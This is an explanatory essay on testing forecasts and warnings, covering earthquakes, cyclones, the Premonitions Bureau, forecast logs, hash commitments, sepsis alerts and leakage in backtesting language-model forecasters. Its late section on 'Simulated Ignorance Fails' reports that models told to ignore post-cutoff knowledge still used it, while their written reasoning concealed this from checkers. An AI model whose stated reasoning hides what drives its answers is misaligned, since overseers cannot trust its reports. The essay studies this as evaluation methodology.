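Bigger earthquakes contribute more, and each contribution shrinks with time and distance. Government agencies in California, Italy, Japan and elsewhere use the model in their forecasts. It has known faults, such as being unable to represent one earthquake making another *less* likely, so a better model ought to be possible.

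*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) tested five neural networks against ETAS on Californian earthquakes, and none beat it. Researchers had previously reported good results for all five, but without comparing them with ETAS. One earlier benchmark had used a clustering model that accounted for when past earthquakes happened but not where. However, two other networks that forecast only the timing of earthquakes had shown moderate gains over a timing-only version of ETAS.

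In *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019), Mignan and Broccardo built an even simpler baseline from the statistical relation between the numbers of small and large earthquakes. Its scores were similar to those published for neural networks. Mignan and Broccardo cautioned that this doesn't prove the baseline is equally good, only that the two should be compared.

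*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) makes such a comparison for a network from Alim's earlier preprint. The network forecasts weekly earthquake counts in each square of a map of the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains. It had looked better than a simple linear model, but the advantage disappeared once Alim gave the linear model a separate average for each square. In the factory, this would mean giving each machine its own failure rate. The network was still 3.4 percent better on a standard measure of error, but all of that came from one square in one week, out of 4,420 such cases. Without that case, the network was 0.7 percent worse.

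Alim also found a serious fault in ETAS. Over 144 test weeks, the version tested predicted fewer than one case of a square having three or more earthquakes in a week, but there were six. So the standard rule can be badly wrong about the busiest weeks, which matter most to anyone who needs a warning. Adding one parameter to allow for more variable counts, without using a neural network, raised the prediction to 4.45.

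Beating the best available rule doesn't make a forecast good, because the rule may be poor. From 2007 to 2018, 27 models automatically produced more than 50,000 next-day earthquake forecasts for California, before anyone knew what would happen. In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues checked these forecasts against 597 earthquakes. About two-thirds of the models were consistent with the locations of the earthquakes, but only about a quarter were consistent with the number. To measure what the changing daily forecasts added, the researchers compared them with a model that gives each place a fixed earthquake rate. This comparison fairly credits a model for accounting for how earthquakes cluster, but a new AI system should also have to beat the models that already do so.

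In June 2026 news reports described another AI system, from the GFZ research centre in Germany, that looks for changes in groups of small earthquakes. Deutschlandfunk's *Erdbeben-Warnsignale durch KI entdecken* (2026) reports that in tests on past data, the system recognized critical foreshocks weeks to months before large earthquakes. Zee News' *AI ने किया कमाल* adds that it found signals before large earthquakes in Turkey and Chile but none before those in Italy in 2016 and Japan in 2024. To judge the system, we also need to know how often small earthquakes changed in the same way and no large one followed. And since ETAS also raises its forecast when small earthquakes cluster, the system's results should be compared with what ETAS would have forecast on the same days.

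### An extra day of warning

Weather models have been tested against much stronger alternatives. When Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted that Hurricane Melissa would rapidly intensify, it beat the simple rule that a storm will keep its current strength. But a model that predicted rapid intensification for every storm would also have been right about Melissa, so we can only tell the two models apart by checking their forecasts for other storms.

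Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), published alongside a paper in *Nature* that August, gives results for the cyclones of 2023 and 2024. On average, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as the two-day forecasts of leading earlier models. Testers measure such a gain by taking a rival's average error two days ahead and finding how far ahead the new model can forecast before its average error is as large. The gain was more than 24 hours for a storm's track, intensity and wind extent. A model that predicted rapid intensification for every storm could not have achieved this, because its errors on ordinary storms would have been too large.

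The comparison models included the European weather centre's set of forecasts for storm tracks and a specialized American hurricane model for intensity. Track and intensity forecasts had both been improving for decades, and Google DeepMind equates the gain with about ten years of that progress. An extra day over those models means far more than one over the assumption that a storm will continue as it is.

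The developer calculated the figure itself, using storms that were already over when it ran the test. Franklin's comparison for the 2025 season, when the model had to forecast live, supports the result for tracks. The gain is an average, and the model will do worse than its rivals on some storms, so an extra day is not guaranteed for the next hurricane.

The standard is also rising. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes how the European weather centre ECMWF kept its existing AI weather model and trained a second system to predict that model's errors. On 2025 storms that were not in the training data, the corrected forecasts of wind speed and central pressure were about as good as those of the leading AI systems. A new model would therefore have to beat more than the forecasts of 2024 to be impressive. Google DeepMind has released the code and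 weights of its own cyclone model, so other developers can run it on the same storms as their own models and report whether theirs do better.

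## What must be fixed and recorded before the outcome is known?

People could argue over how many earthquakes the Greek telegrams had predicted because the telegrams left so much unspecified. Small allowances of this kind can turn an unlikely match into a likely one. In a group of 23 people, for example, there is a 50.7 percent chance that at least two share a birthday, because the group contains 253 pairs and any of them could match. This surprises most people, who tend to think about someone sharing their own birthday.

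If birthdays on neighbouring days also count, 14 people are enough for better than even odds, and among 23 the chance is 88.8 percent, according to DasGupta (2005), in *The matching, birthday and the strong birthday problem*. Among seven people there is about a 60 percent chance that two have birthdays within a week of each other, and among four people a 70 percent chance of two within 30 days, by the figures in *birthday surprises* (2005). For the group size that gives even odds, DasGupta quotes an approximation from Diaconis and Mosteller (1989), in *Methods for Studying Coincidences*:

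people needed ≈ 1.2 × √(365 / (2k + 1))

Here k is the number of days by which two birthdays may differ and still match, so 2k + 1 dates match a given birthday. The formula gives 23 people for exact matches, 13 if neighbouring days count (the true answer is 14) and 6 if birthdays within a week of each other count (the true answer is 7).

Counting near misses as correct helps a guesser even more when there are several guesses to get right. DasGupta imagines a self-proclaimed psychic who names every card in a shuffled deck either correctly or one number off. With cards numbered 1 to 5, a random ordering gets every card exactly right 1 time in 120, but it gets every card either right or one number off 1 time in 15.

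Suppose the factory manager opens the sealed file and counts any dangerous failure of the named machine within four weeks as a hit. A machine has a 95 percent chance of running for one week without a dangerous failure and a 0.95⁴ = 81.5 percent chance of doing so for four, so a random warning has an 18.5 percent chance of a hit instead of 5 percent. If the manager also counts failures of one neighbouring machine, each warning covers eight machine-weeks.

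| What counts as a hit | Chance for one random warning | Average hits in 20 | Chance of six or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named machine, one week | 5% | 1 | 0.03% |
| Named machine or neighbour, one week | 9.8% | 2 | 1% |
| Named machine, four weeks | 18.5% | 3.7 | 15% |
| Named machine or neighbour, four weeks | 33.7% | 6.7 | 71% |

Under the loosest rule, a guesser would average more hits than the AI system got. So the manager must not count hits by the rule in the bottom row and then quote the odds from the top row, even if some of the six hits were exact. If the manager would have accepted a neighbour's failure three weeks later as a hit for the AI system, it should also count as a hit for the guesser, even if none of the AI system's hits depended on it.

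A record that predates an outcome can still match it by luck. *What a coincidence!* (Grimmett, 1998) describes claims that the Hebrew text of the Old Testament contains coded predictions, including one of the 1995 murder of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin. The text is older than the murder, but people who search it for a known event can keep looking until some arrangement of letters fits. Critics reply that such coincidences are bound to occur.

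### The Premonitions Bureau

On 21 October 1966 a coal tip slid down a mountainside onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. John Barker, a psychiatrist interested in the paranormal, went there the next day and heard that some of the children had foreseen the disaster. A week later, at Barker's request, the London *Evening Standard* asked its readers whether they had foreseen it, and 76 people replied. Moran (2022), reviewing Sam Knight's book on the episode, points out that these replies were poor evidence because Barker collected them after the event. People who had dreamt of a disaster that never happened had no reason to write in.

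Barker and the newspaper's science editor, Peter Fairley, therefore opened a Premonitions Bureau on 4 January 1967 and invited readers to send in their forebodings before anything happened. They date-stamped each one. According to *The Premonitions Bureau*, an article by the television channel Sky History, Fairley devised a scoring system with five points for unusualness, five for accuracy and one for timing.

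Giving credit for unusualness was sensible, since a prediction of rain deserves less credit than a prediction of an avalanche. But a prediction could score 10 points out of 11 with the timing completely wrong. If the scorer added the points, an outlandish prediction that matched nothing could still get five. The article doesn't give the score needed for a hit, and rating "accuracy" depended heavily on the scorer's judgment.

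In 18 months the Bureau received 723 predictions by one count and nearly 1,000 by another. It recorded 18 hits, or 2.5 percent of the 723. Twelve of the hits came from two people, a piano teacher named Kathleen Middleton and a Post Office switchboard operator named Alan Hencher. The psychologist Richard Wiseman, in *A data bank for the nation's dreams and visions*, writes that over 90 percent of the reports did not seem to match any later event and that none prevented a disaster.

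The Bureau's first major hit was a plane crash. An extract from Knight's book, printed with Wiseman's review, describes how Hencher telephoned Barker at 6 a.m. on 21 March 1967 to predict it. Barker took notes, so we can compare the prediction with the Cyprus crash that the newspaper matched to it.

| | Hencher's prediction | The crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | Caravelle, a jet | Britannia, a turboprop |
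| When the trouble began | Soon after take-off | While trying to land in a storm |
| Place | Unknown, but over mountains | A hill near Nicosia |
| People on board | 123 or 124 | 130 |
| Survivors | One | Four |
| Date | None given | 20 April 1967 |

Hencher's figure of 124 was for the people on board, and the final death toll was 126, but the match looked uncanny because the *Evening Standard*'s headline the next morning said that 124 people had died. Later retellings have made the match look closer. Sky History's article says Hencher predicted a crash "in the Mediterranean" that would *kill* 123 or 124 people, although in Knight's account Hencher could not tell where it would happen. The crash came nine days after the call in Knight's extract and thirty days after it in the article. Thirty is right if Hencher called on 21 March.

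Hencher predicted a crash over high ground that would kill nearly everyone on a large airliner, and Knight calls the Nicosia crash the sixth worst in aviation history at the time. That match is some evidence, but to judge how much, we would need to know how many crashes Barker and Fairley would have accepted, and over how many months. Without a closing date, a prediction like this stays open until a crash fits it. The warnings about Barker show this problem more clearly. In early 1968 both Hencher and Middleton began to fear for Barker's life, and Barker died that August, aged 44. Everyone dies eventually, so a warning of death without a date can't turn out false.

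The Bureau was still a great improvement on the Aberfan appeal, because it also recorded the predictions that failed. Its totals show that people who send premonitions to a newspaper are nearly always wrong, but they don't show whether 18 hits were more than guesswork would have produced, or whether Hencher and Middleton did better than other people. Their 12 combined hits would be remarkable out of 20 predictions, but much less so out of 300.

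### What belongs in a forecast log

A *forecast log* is a dated, unalterable record of every warning and every case in which the system gave no warning. It needs a *matching rule*, fixed in advance, that defines which events fulfill a warning. An entry for one of the factory's warnings might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Reason for recording it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact wording | "Do not run machine 7 this week" | Paraphrases drift towards the outcome |
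| Time of issue | Monday, 05:40 | The failure may already have begun |
| System version | 2.3 | An updated system may perform differently |
| Inputs available | Sensor data and maintenance notes up to midnight on Sunday | Testers can check whether something gave the answer away |
| Target | Machine 7 only | Neighbouring machines don't count |
| Time window | Monday 06:00 to the next Monday 06:00 | Next Tuesday's failure doesn't count |
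| Matching rule | An unplanned stop in which a guard, brake or pressurized part fails | Ordinary jams don't count |
| Judge | An engineer from another plant, who has not seen the warnings | Knowing about a warning could affect the verdict |
| Silence | No warning for the other 19 machines | Without these entries there are no misses to count |

The recorded time of a warning needs to include the hour. One of Middleton's best-known hits was a vision of a terrified astronaut in April 1967, when the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in a crash landing. By one account, Komarov had died earlier on the day of the vision, though the news was not yet out, in which case the vision would still be hard to explain but would not be a prediction.

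The log needs an entry for each of the 980 machine-weeks without a warning, and these entries make up most of it. If one is missing, nobody can tell whether the system ran and gave no warning, the server was down, or someone deleted an embarrassing message. Weeks when the server was down should have a separate label, because the system made no forecast then.

The matching rule should also cover awkward cases, such as a brake that fails late on Sunday night but goes unnoticed until Monday, or a machine that is switched off for half the week for cleaning, as machine 7 might be. When the people who write the rule meet a case it doesn't cover, they should decide it without knowing whether there was a warning, write down the decision and apply it to every similar case.

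### "Avoid the bridge"

A message like "Avoid the bridge" doesn't specify a harm or an end date, and may not make clear which bridge is meant. If the system can answer questions, the simplest remedy is to ask for the missing details straight away. Otherwise, someone has to choose an interpretation before the outcome is known and record it beside the original words. The interpretation could be "Between 06:00 on 1 March and 06:00 on 8 March, an event on the Mill Street bridge will kill someone or put someone in hospital, according to the ambulance service's records."

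An outsider can now score the warning and work out how likely it is to come true by chance. Suppose the bridge averages two such accidents a year, at random times. The chance of at least one is 4 percent in a given week and 86 percent over the next year. If breakdowns and traffic jams also counted, the warning might come true every morning.

A strict reading can unfairly count a warning as a false alarm. This would happen if the system had picked up signs of a cracked support, and engineers found the crack and closed the bridge before anyone got hurt. Testers can guard against this by also recording a wider reading that includes emergency closures, with its own probability of coming true. They should say in advance which reading decides the main result, or they will be tempted to pick the one that came true. They should also use the same wording for every similar warning, so that the reading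 doesn't depend on how much someone already trusts the system.

### Judges who have not seen the warnings

Applying even a clear rule takes some judgement. In a blind medical study, the subjects don't know which group they are in, and in a double-blind study the experimenters don't know either, as Norvig explains in *Warning Signs in Experimental Design and Interpretation*. The factory can similarly give its judge a list of every stoppage during the year, with all mention of warnings removed, and ask which were dangerous. Someone else compares the answers with the sealed file only after the judge has finished.

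Suppose two of the six hits were really just jams, and a judge who had read the file called them dangerous because the AI system had warned about those machines. The true number of hits would be four. A guesser would get four or more about 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.03 percent for six or more, so these two misjudgments would make the record look about 50 times harder to achieve by luck. A judge who was equally lenient about every jam in the factory would do much less harm, because the base rate would rise too and the guesser would also get more hits.

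Barker and Fairley already had Hencher's prediction when they read about the crash, and they noticed the resemblance immediately. When predictions are too vague to score by a strict rule, testers could mix the real ones with decoys, such as the same predictions with different dates, and ask a judge who doesn't know which are which to match them all to the news. If the decoys match nearly as many disasters as the originals, the matches are weak evidence of foresight.

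### Sealing a warning with a hash

If the vendor keeps the factory's sealed file, an outsider can't be sure that nobody has rewritten it. A *cryptographic commitment* solves this by letting the vendor keep a text secret and later prove that it existed on a certain date. It relies on a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Solipsys' *The Birthday Paradox* compares the hash to a fingerprint and explains that even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different hash.

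On Monday the vendor adds a long random number to the warning, runs both through the hash function and publishes the hash somewhere the vendor can't alter it, such as a newspaper. A week later the vendor reveals the warning and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, the foreman could discover the warning on Monday morning by hashing the same message for each of the 20 machines and seeing which hash matched.

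A dishonest vendor might try to prepare two different warnings with the same hash and reveal whichever came true. The birthday formula estimates how hard this is, with possible hashes in place of the 365 days. Some older hashes were only 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. A vendor who kept changing the wording slightly would have even odds of finding two that matched after about 80,000 attempts. With a modern 256-bit hash, even odds would take about 4 × 10³⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

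The hash proves that the warning is at least as old as the hash, but not that it was the only warning. Suppose a vendor publishes 20 hashes every Monday, one for each machine, and each hides a message that its machine will fail that week. When a machine fails, the vendor reveals only that machine's message. After 50 weeks, if 50 machines have failed, the vendor can show 50 correct, honestly dated warnings and no missed failures, while the other 950 hashes remain unopened.

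Testers can count every unopened hash as a false alarm, but only if they know about all of them, and the vendor may have published some under another name. It is safer to agree before the trial that the vendor will deposit one hash a week with an outside body, covering the entries for all 20 machines. If each week's file also contains the previous week's hash, nobody can alter or remove an old file without breaking the link to the next one.

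Selective memory can have the same effect without any cryptography. Tuerkheimer and Vyse (1997) scored predictions by psychics and by experts and found neither group accurate. The psychics made 13.3 predictions each on average, and 6 percent came true. The experts averaged 7.3, and 16 percent came true, a difference in accuracy that was not statistically significant. At a 6 percent success rate, a psychic who makes 13 predictions gets nearly one right on average, and can publicize that one the next year if nobody asks about the other twelve.

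### Forecasting when an AI model will learn something

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used many of these precautions to forecast when, during training, a small language model would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If B followed A once, the model predicts B the next time A appears. Induction tends to appear suddenly, but before it does, part of the network begins to attend to the previous word. Howe used this change as the warning sign.

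Howe first trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting point. The models acquired induction between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training, typically 975 steps after the warning sign. Howe used these results to derive a rule that induction will follow 825 to 1,125 steps after the sign reaches a set strength. Howe then fixed every number in the rule, publicly recorded the rule, trained new models and scored the forecasts once.

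All ten forecasts were right for wider models trained on text with less repetition, and nine of ten were right for models trained on a different artificial language. Howe also trained six models in a way that prevented them from acquiring induction, and the rule gave no false alarms for them. The forecast window of 300 steps was small compared with the 1,750 steps over which induction had arrived in the first 30 models, so the correct forecasts were informative. A simple rule based on the model's overall training error had ranked those 30 models just as well, but it gave only about 50 steps' notice.

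Howe then tried to break the rule and found two ways it failed. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size during training more than doubled the delay between the sign and the ability, so the fixed window no longer worked. In a language where attending to the previous word was useful for other reasons, the sign appeared in all ten models that could not acquire induction. Requiring a second sign at the same time removed those false alarms.

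Looking back over 80 training runs, Howe noticed that the warning sign usually came about 84 percent of the way to induction, however long the process took. Because it is easy to find patterns by accident when looking back, Howe fixed a new rule based on this pattern before testing it on five new models with a learning rate that had not been used before. All five forecasts were right.

One of Howe's definitions also failed. It dated an ability from when it reached half its highest level in that training run, so a single extreme value late in training could raise the highest level and shift the date. Howe replaced it with a fixed level and reported the change. A matching rule written in advance can still be bad, and the honest fix is to change it openly and start a new test.

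The study covers one ability in small models, and Howe doesn't claim that the method would work for the largest ones. The dated records are in Howe's own public repository, so no independent body vouches for them. But Howe published the failed predictions along with the successful ones, which the 50-hit vendor could not have done without weakening its case.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and oversee its operation, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

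None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems after delays in preparing technical standards had made compliance harder than expected. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Slovenian regulator confirms the 2027 date in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

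Whether the factory's system would count as high-risk depends partly on how the vendor describes it. Under the new regulation, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if the provider intends it only to improve performance. The vendor might therefore face different duties if it sold the same software as "warnings of dangerous failures" rather than "help with maintenance planning". The regulation also amends the EU's separate rules on machinery, which the vendor would have to check.

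A log kept for legal reasons could supply several of the fields a tester needs. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests meeting Article 12 of the EU AI Act by recording the system's outputs and identifiers for the data and training run behind each version. It doesn't mention a matching rule, a blind judge or publication in advance. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* finds that typical logs also leave out how people worked with the software, recording only what the software did. In the factory, such a log might include the warning about machine 7 but not whether the foreman read it.

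The Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months. The factory's trial lasts 50 weeks, so a vendor who kept logs only for the minimum period could delete the first warnings before anyone had scored them.

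## Could the answer have leaked into the test?

A warning can be specific, properly dated and correct, and still be useless. If the factory's AI system only repeats a technician's note about machine 7 and the machine then fails, the forecast log will show a hit, but staff already knew where to look. Hospitals have this problem on a large scale, because their AI systems use medical records, which are full of steps doctors took when they already suspected a problem.

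### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the records software in many American hospitals, gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more sets off an alert.

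Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked the model's scores for 77,582 stays at that hospital. Sepsis developed in 3,766 of them, a base rate of 4.9 percent. They graded the model three times. The first time, they counted every score up to discharge. The second time, they counted only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The third time, they also dropped every score that came after the first sign of treatment, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps doctors diagnose sepsis).

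| Scores counted | AUROC | Success rate | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

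The top row includes alerts sent after sepsis had set in, which aren't forecasts. The middle row isn't a fair test either, because in 85 percent of the sepsis cases doctors had ordered one of the four treatments or tests before the patient met the criteria. Only the bottom row is limited to alerts that could have given doctors new information, and their success rate is no better than the base rate. Picking a fifth of the patients at random would also have caught a fifth of the sepsis cases and been right 5 percent of the time.

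The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects some of the model's inputs encode doctors' suspicions. Those inputs included antibiotic orders. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers also defined the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened. The model was therefore partly learning to predict what doctors would do.

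An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data, which could explain some of the fall without any leakage. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began, and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore divided the patients into five groups by number of orders. In every group, the model did worse using predictions made before treatment than using those made before the criteria were met, though the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose. They also built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. With the earlier cut-off, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

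The simple model lost 0.09 with no orders to copy from, and the Epic model lost 0.15. By that comparison, the earlier cut-off alone could explain more than half of the Epic model's fall. The scoring may also have pushed the Epic model's result slightly below a coin toss, because it counted each patient's highest score, and patients with more hours before the cut-off had more chances to reach a high one. The model still doesn't work as an early warning, but not all of its drop is evidence of copying.

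A 2021 evaluation at the same hospital had already found the model weak. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Alerts were most likely to help sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, but the model flagged only 183 such patients, or 7 percent of the 2,552 with sepsis.

In response to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals with different workflows had studied the same model and reported fewer deaths from sepsis and quicker antibiotics. This doesn't address whether the answer leaked into the test. Those results could be true even if the model only repeats what someone on the ward already suspects, since a reminder can speed up treatment.

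### The version that replaced it

Epic also says that hospitals using an updated version have seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives, according to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review. Outside tests mostly support this. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The original version did worse in all four health systems.

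With the alert level set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of the new version's alerts were right, three to eleven times the base rate. But those figures include some alerts sent after doctors had begun to act, as long as the patient had not yet met the criteria for sepsis. Doctors could also see the alerts, and the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could make the patient more likely to count as a case. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version came in, so this effect was probably small.

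Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem with a silent trial, in which the software stored the scores but showed them to no one. The trial covered 198,494 visits to hospitals in one Massachusetts system. Under the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues also used, the AUROC was 0.89, and it didn't fall when the researchers counted only scores from before blood cultures and antibiotics. Counting only scores from before the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. But a measure that averages the success rate over all possible alert levels rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so this cut-off probably changed the mix of patients as well as the information the model had.

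The answer can also get in through the scoring. Many studies grade a patient who developed sepsis on the highest score in the hours just before it began, and everyone else on the highest score of the whole stay. Nobody at the bedside could select scores that way, because it requires knowing when sepsis will begin. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tried this method on the new version at three Massachusetts hospitals and got an AUROC of 0.86. They then graded the recent scores at each hour by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the success rate from 14.5 percent to 4 percent. (The chance of sepsis in any given eight hours is much lower than over a whole stay, so 4 percent is not as close to guessing as it looks.)

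These hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, but the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had. Their AUROC for individual scores was 0.75 to 0.85 when the researchers looked 12 hours ahead. The new version seems to give some real warning, but how much depends on the hospital and the method of counting. As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using it and more than 100 still had the original.

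### Questions whose answers are already known

A language model may have learned the answer in training, if its training text describes the event. Live forecasting contests use events that haven't happened yet, but waiting for the outcomes takes months or years, so researchers often test models on past events instead, a method called *backtesting*. A fair backtest would give the model only what people knew on some past date, which is hard to arrange.

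The choice of questions can itself give away the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A test in 2025 could include this question because the answer was by then known to be no. A "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a model that knows the date of the test can rule it out without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

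Paleka and colleagues found that, for this reason, at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published test set and at least 10 percent in another needed no forecasting. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event have a different flaw, which is that their details can hint at the answer. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, and it is hard to imagine anyone asking that beforehand. Simple classifiers could get more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions in that set right by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

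### Search results from the future

Many forecasting systems search the web, so researchers restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages from January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October.

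Correctly dated pages can give hints too, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return later information in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, searched Google for pages dated before each question opened, and had a language model grade nearly 39,000 results. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41 percent, at least one revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 percent.

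One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. For a question about war between the United States and Iran, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. A forecaster could infer the answer from that omission, and a filter that looks for forbidden facts would have trouble catching it.

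The researchers then gave a language model different sets of these pages and compared its *Brier scores*. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and always answering "50 percent" gives 0.25. With only clean pages, the model scored 0.24, about the same as with no pages. With pages that leaked major information, it scored 0.11. All 93 questions in this comparison had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the effect on an ordinary test would be smaller.

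Limiting searches to a frozen archive prevents this kind of leak. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 216 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models could search an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, but only those written before a date set for each question. All nine models were older than the events. Searching still improved the Brier scores of eight of them, in one case from 0.234 to 0.179, so search can help without leaks.

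But that gain is probably inflated, because Ye and colleagues chose the questions using a program that knew the outcomes. The program looked for strong evidence in earlier Reddit posts, mainly by scoring how well they supported what later happened. Reading Reddit ought to help with questions picked that way.

Even a clean archive can contain other people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may match human forecasters by finding and copying their predictions, much as the sepsis model could copy the doctors. Ye and colleagues therefore also use the crowd as the baseline rule, comparing each forecast with the market price at the same moment, so a model that merely repeats the price will tie with the baseline.

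### What the model remembers

Cleaning up the search doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so some researchers tell it to use only knowledge from before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models with 477 questions. The models had done much better on events from before their training data ended than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48 percent of that gap. It closed 91 percent for business questions and 33 percent for politics. Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem, since about 98 percent of the reasoning checked contained no facts from after the set date.

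A model can forecast earlier events better than later ones even when nothing has leaked, so that gap in accuracy does not measure leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They tested five leading models only on events that came after each model's training data ended, so none could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did better on the earlier events. A model has more relevant knowledge about the month after its training data ends than about the following year, so its forecasts should get worse with time.

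Some of the gap that Li and colleagues found may have the same cause. Their better evidence comes from questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136 on these questions, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended that September, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on later events. Even here, DeepSeek's extra data would have covered the run-up to the events as well as the outcomes.

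Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone can't separate these effects. The score shows only a difference:

measured error = error without leakage − improvement from leakage

If the measured error is 0.15, the model may be a good forecaster with no leakage, or a poor one with a true error of 0.25 that leakage lowered by 0.10. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show how much leakage had lowered it.

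Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model would have given an event a 30 percent chance, and the event happened. The squared error is 0.7² = 0.49. If the model partly remembers an article about the event, and this moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 65 percent, the error falls to 0.35², or about 0.12, a reduction of three-quarters. Leakage also improves scores most on surprising outcomes, where a forecaster without it would have done worst.

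Zhang and Stadie estimate the leak by looking for a sudden jump in error at the date when the training data end. Stale knowledge should make forecasts worse gradually, but memorized outcomes stop at that date. They tested the method on two copies of a model, which they had trained on the same news-style documents except that one copy's set had the outcomes removed. The copy that had seen the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052, and the other showed a jump of 0.012. The true effect on the planted questions averaged 0.024, so the method detected the leak but overestimated it by a factor of about two.

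None of four leading models showed a significant jump at its own date when compared with models from other companies. One of the four, GPT-5.5, did show a jump of 0.078 when compared instead with forecasts that related models had made live. The comparisons between companies could not reliably detect leaks smaller than 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model, so they don't rule out smaller leaks in the other three.

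*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a program meant to remove leaks from a model's forecasts. It splits the model's written reasoning into separate claims, checks when each became public, discards any that appeared after the cutoff date and makes a new forecast from the rest. Without the program, leaked claims made up 5 to 13 percent of the reasoning of models using date-limited search, with each claim weighted by its influence on the forecast. The program cut that share by 83 to 89 percent, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

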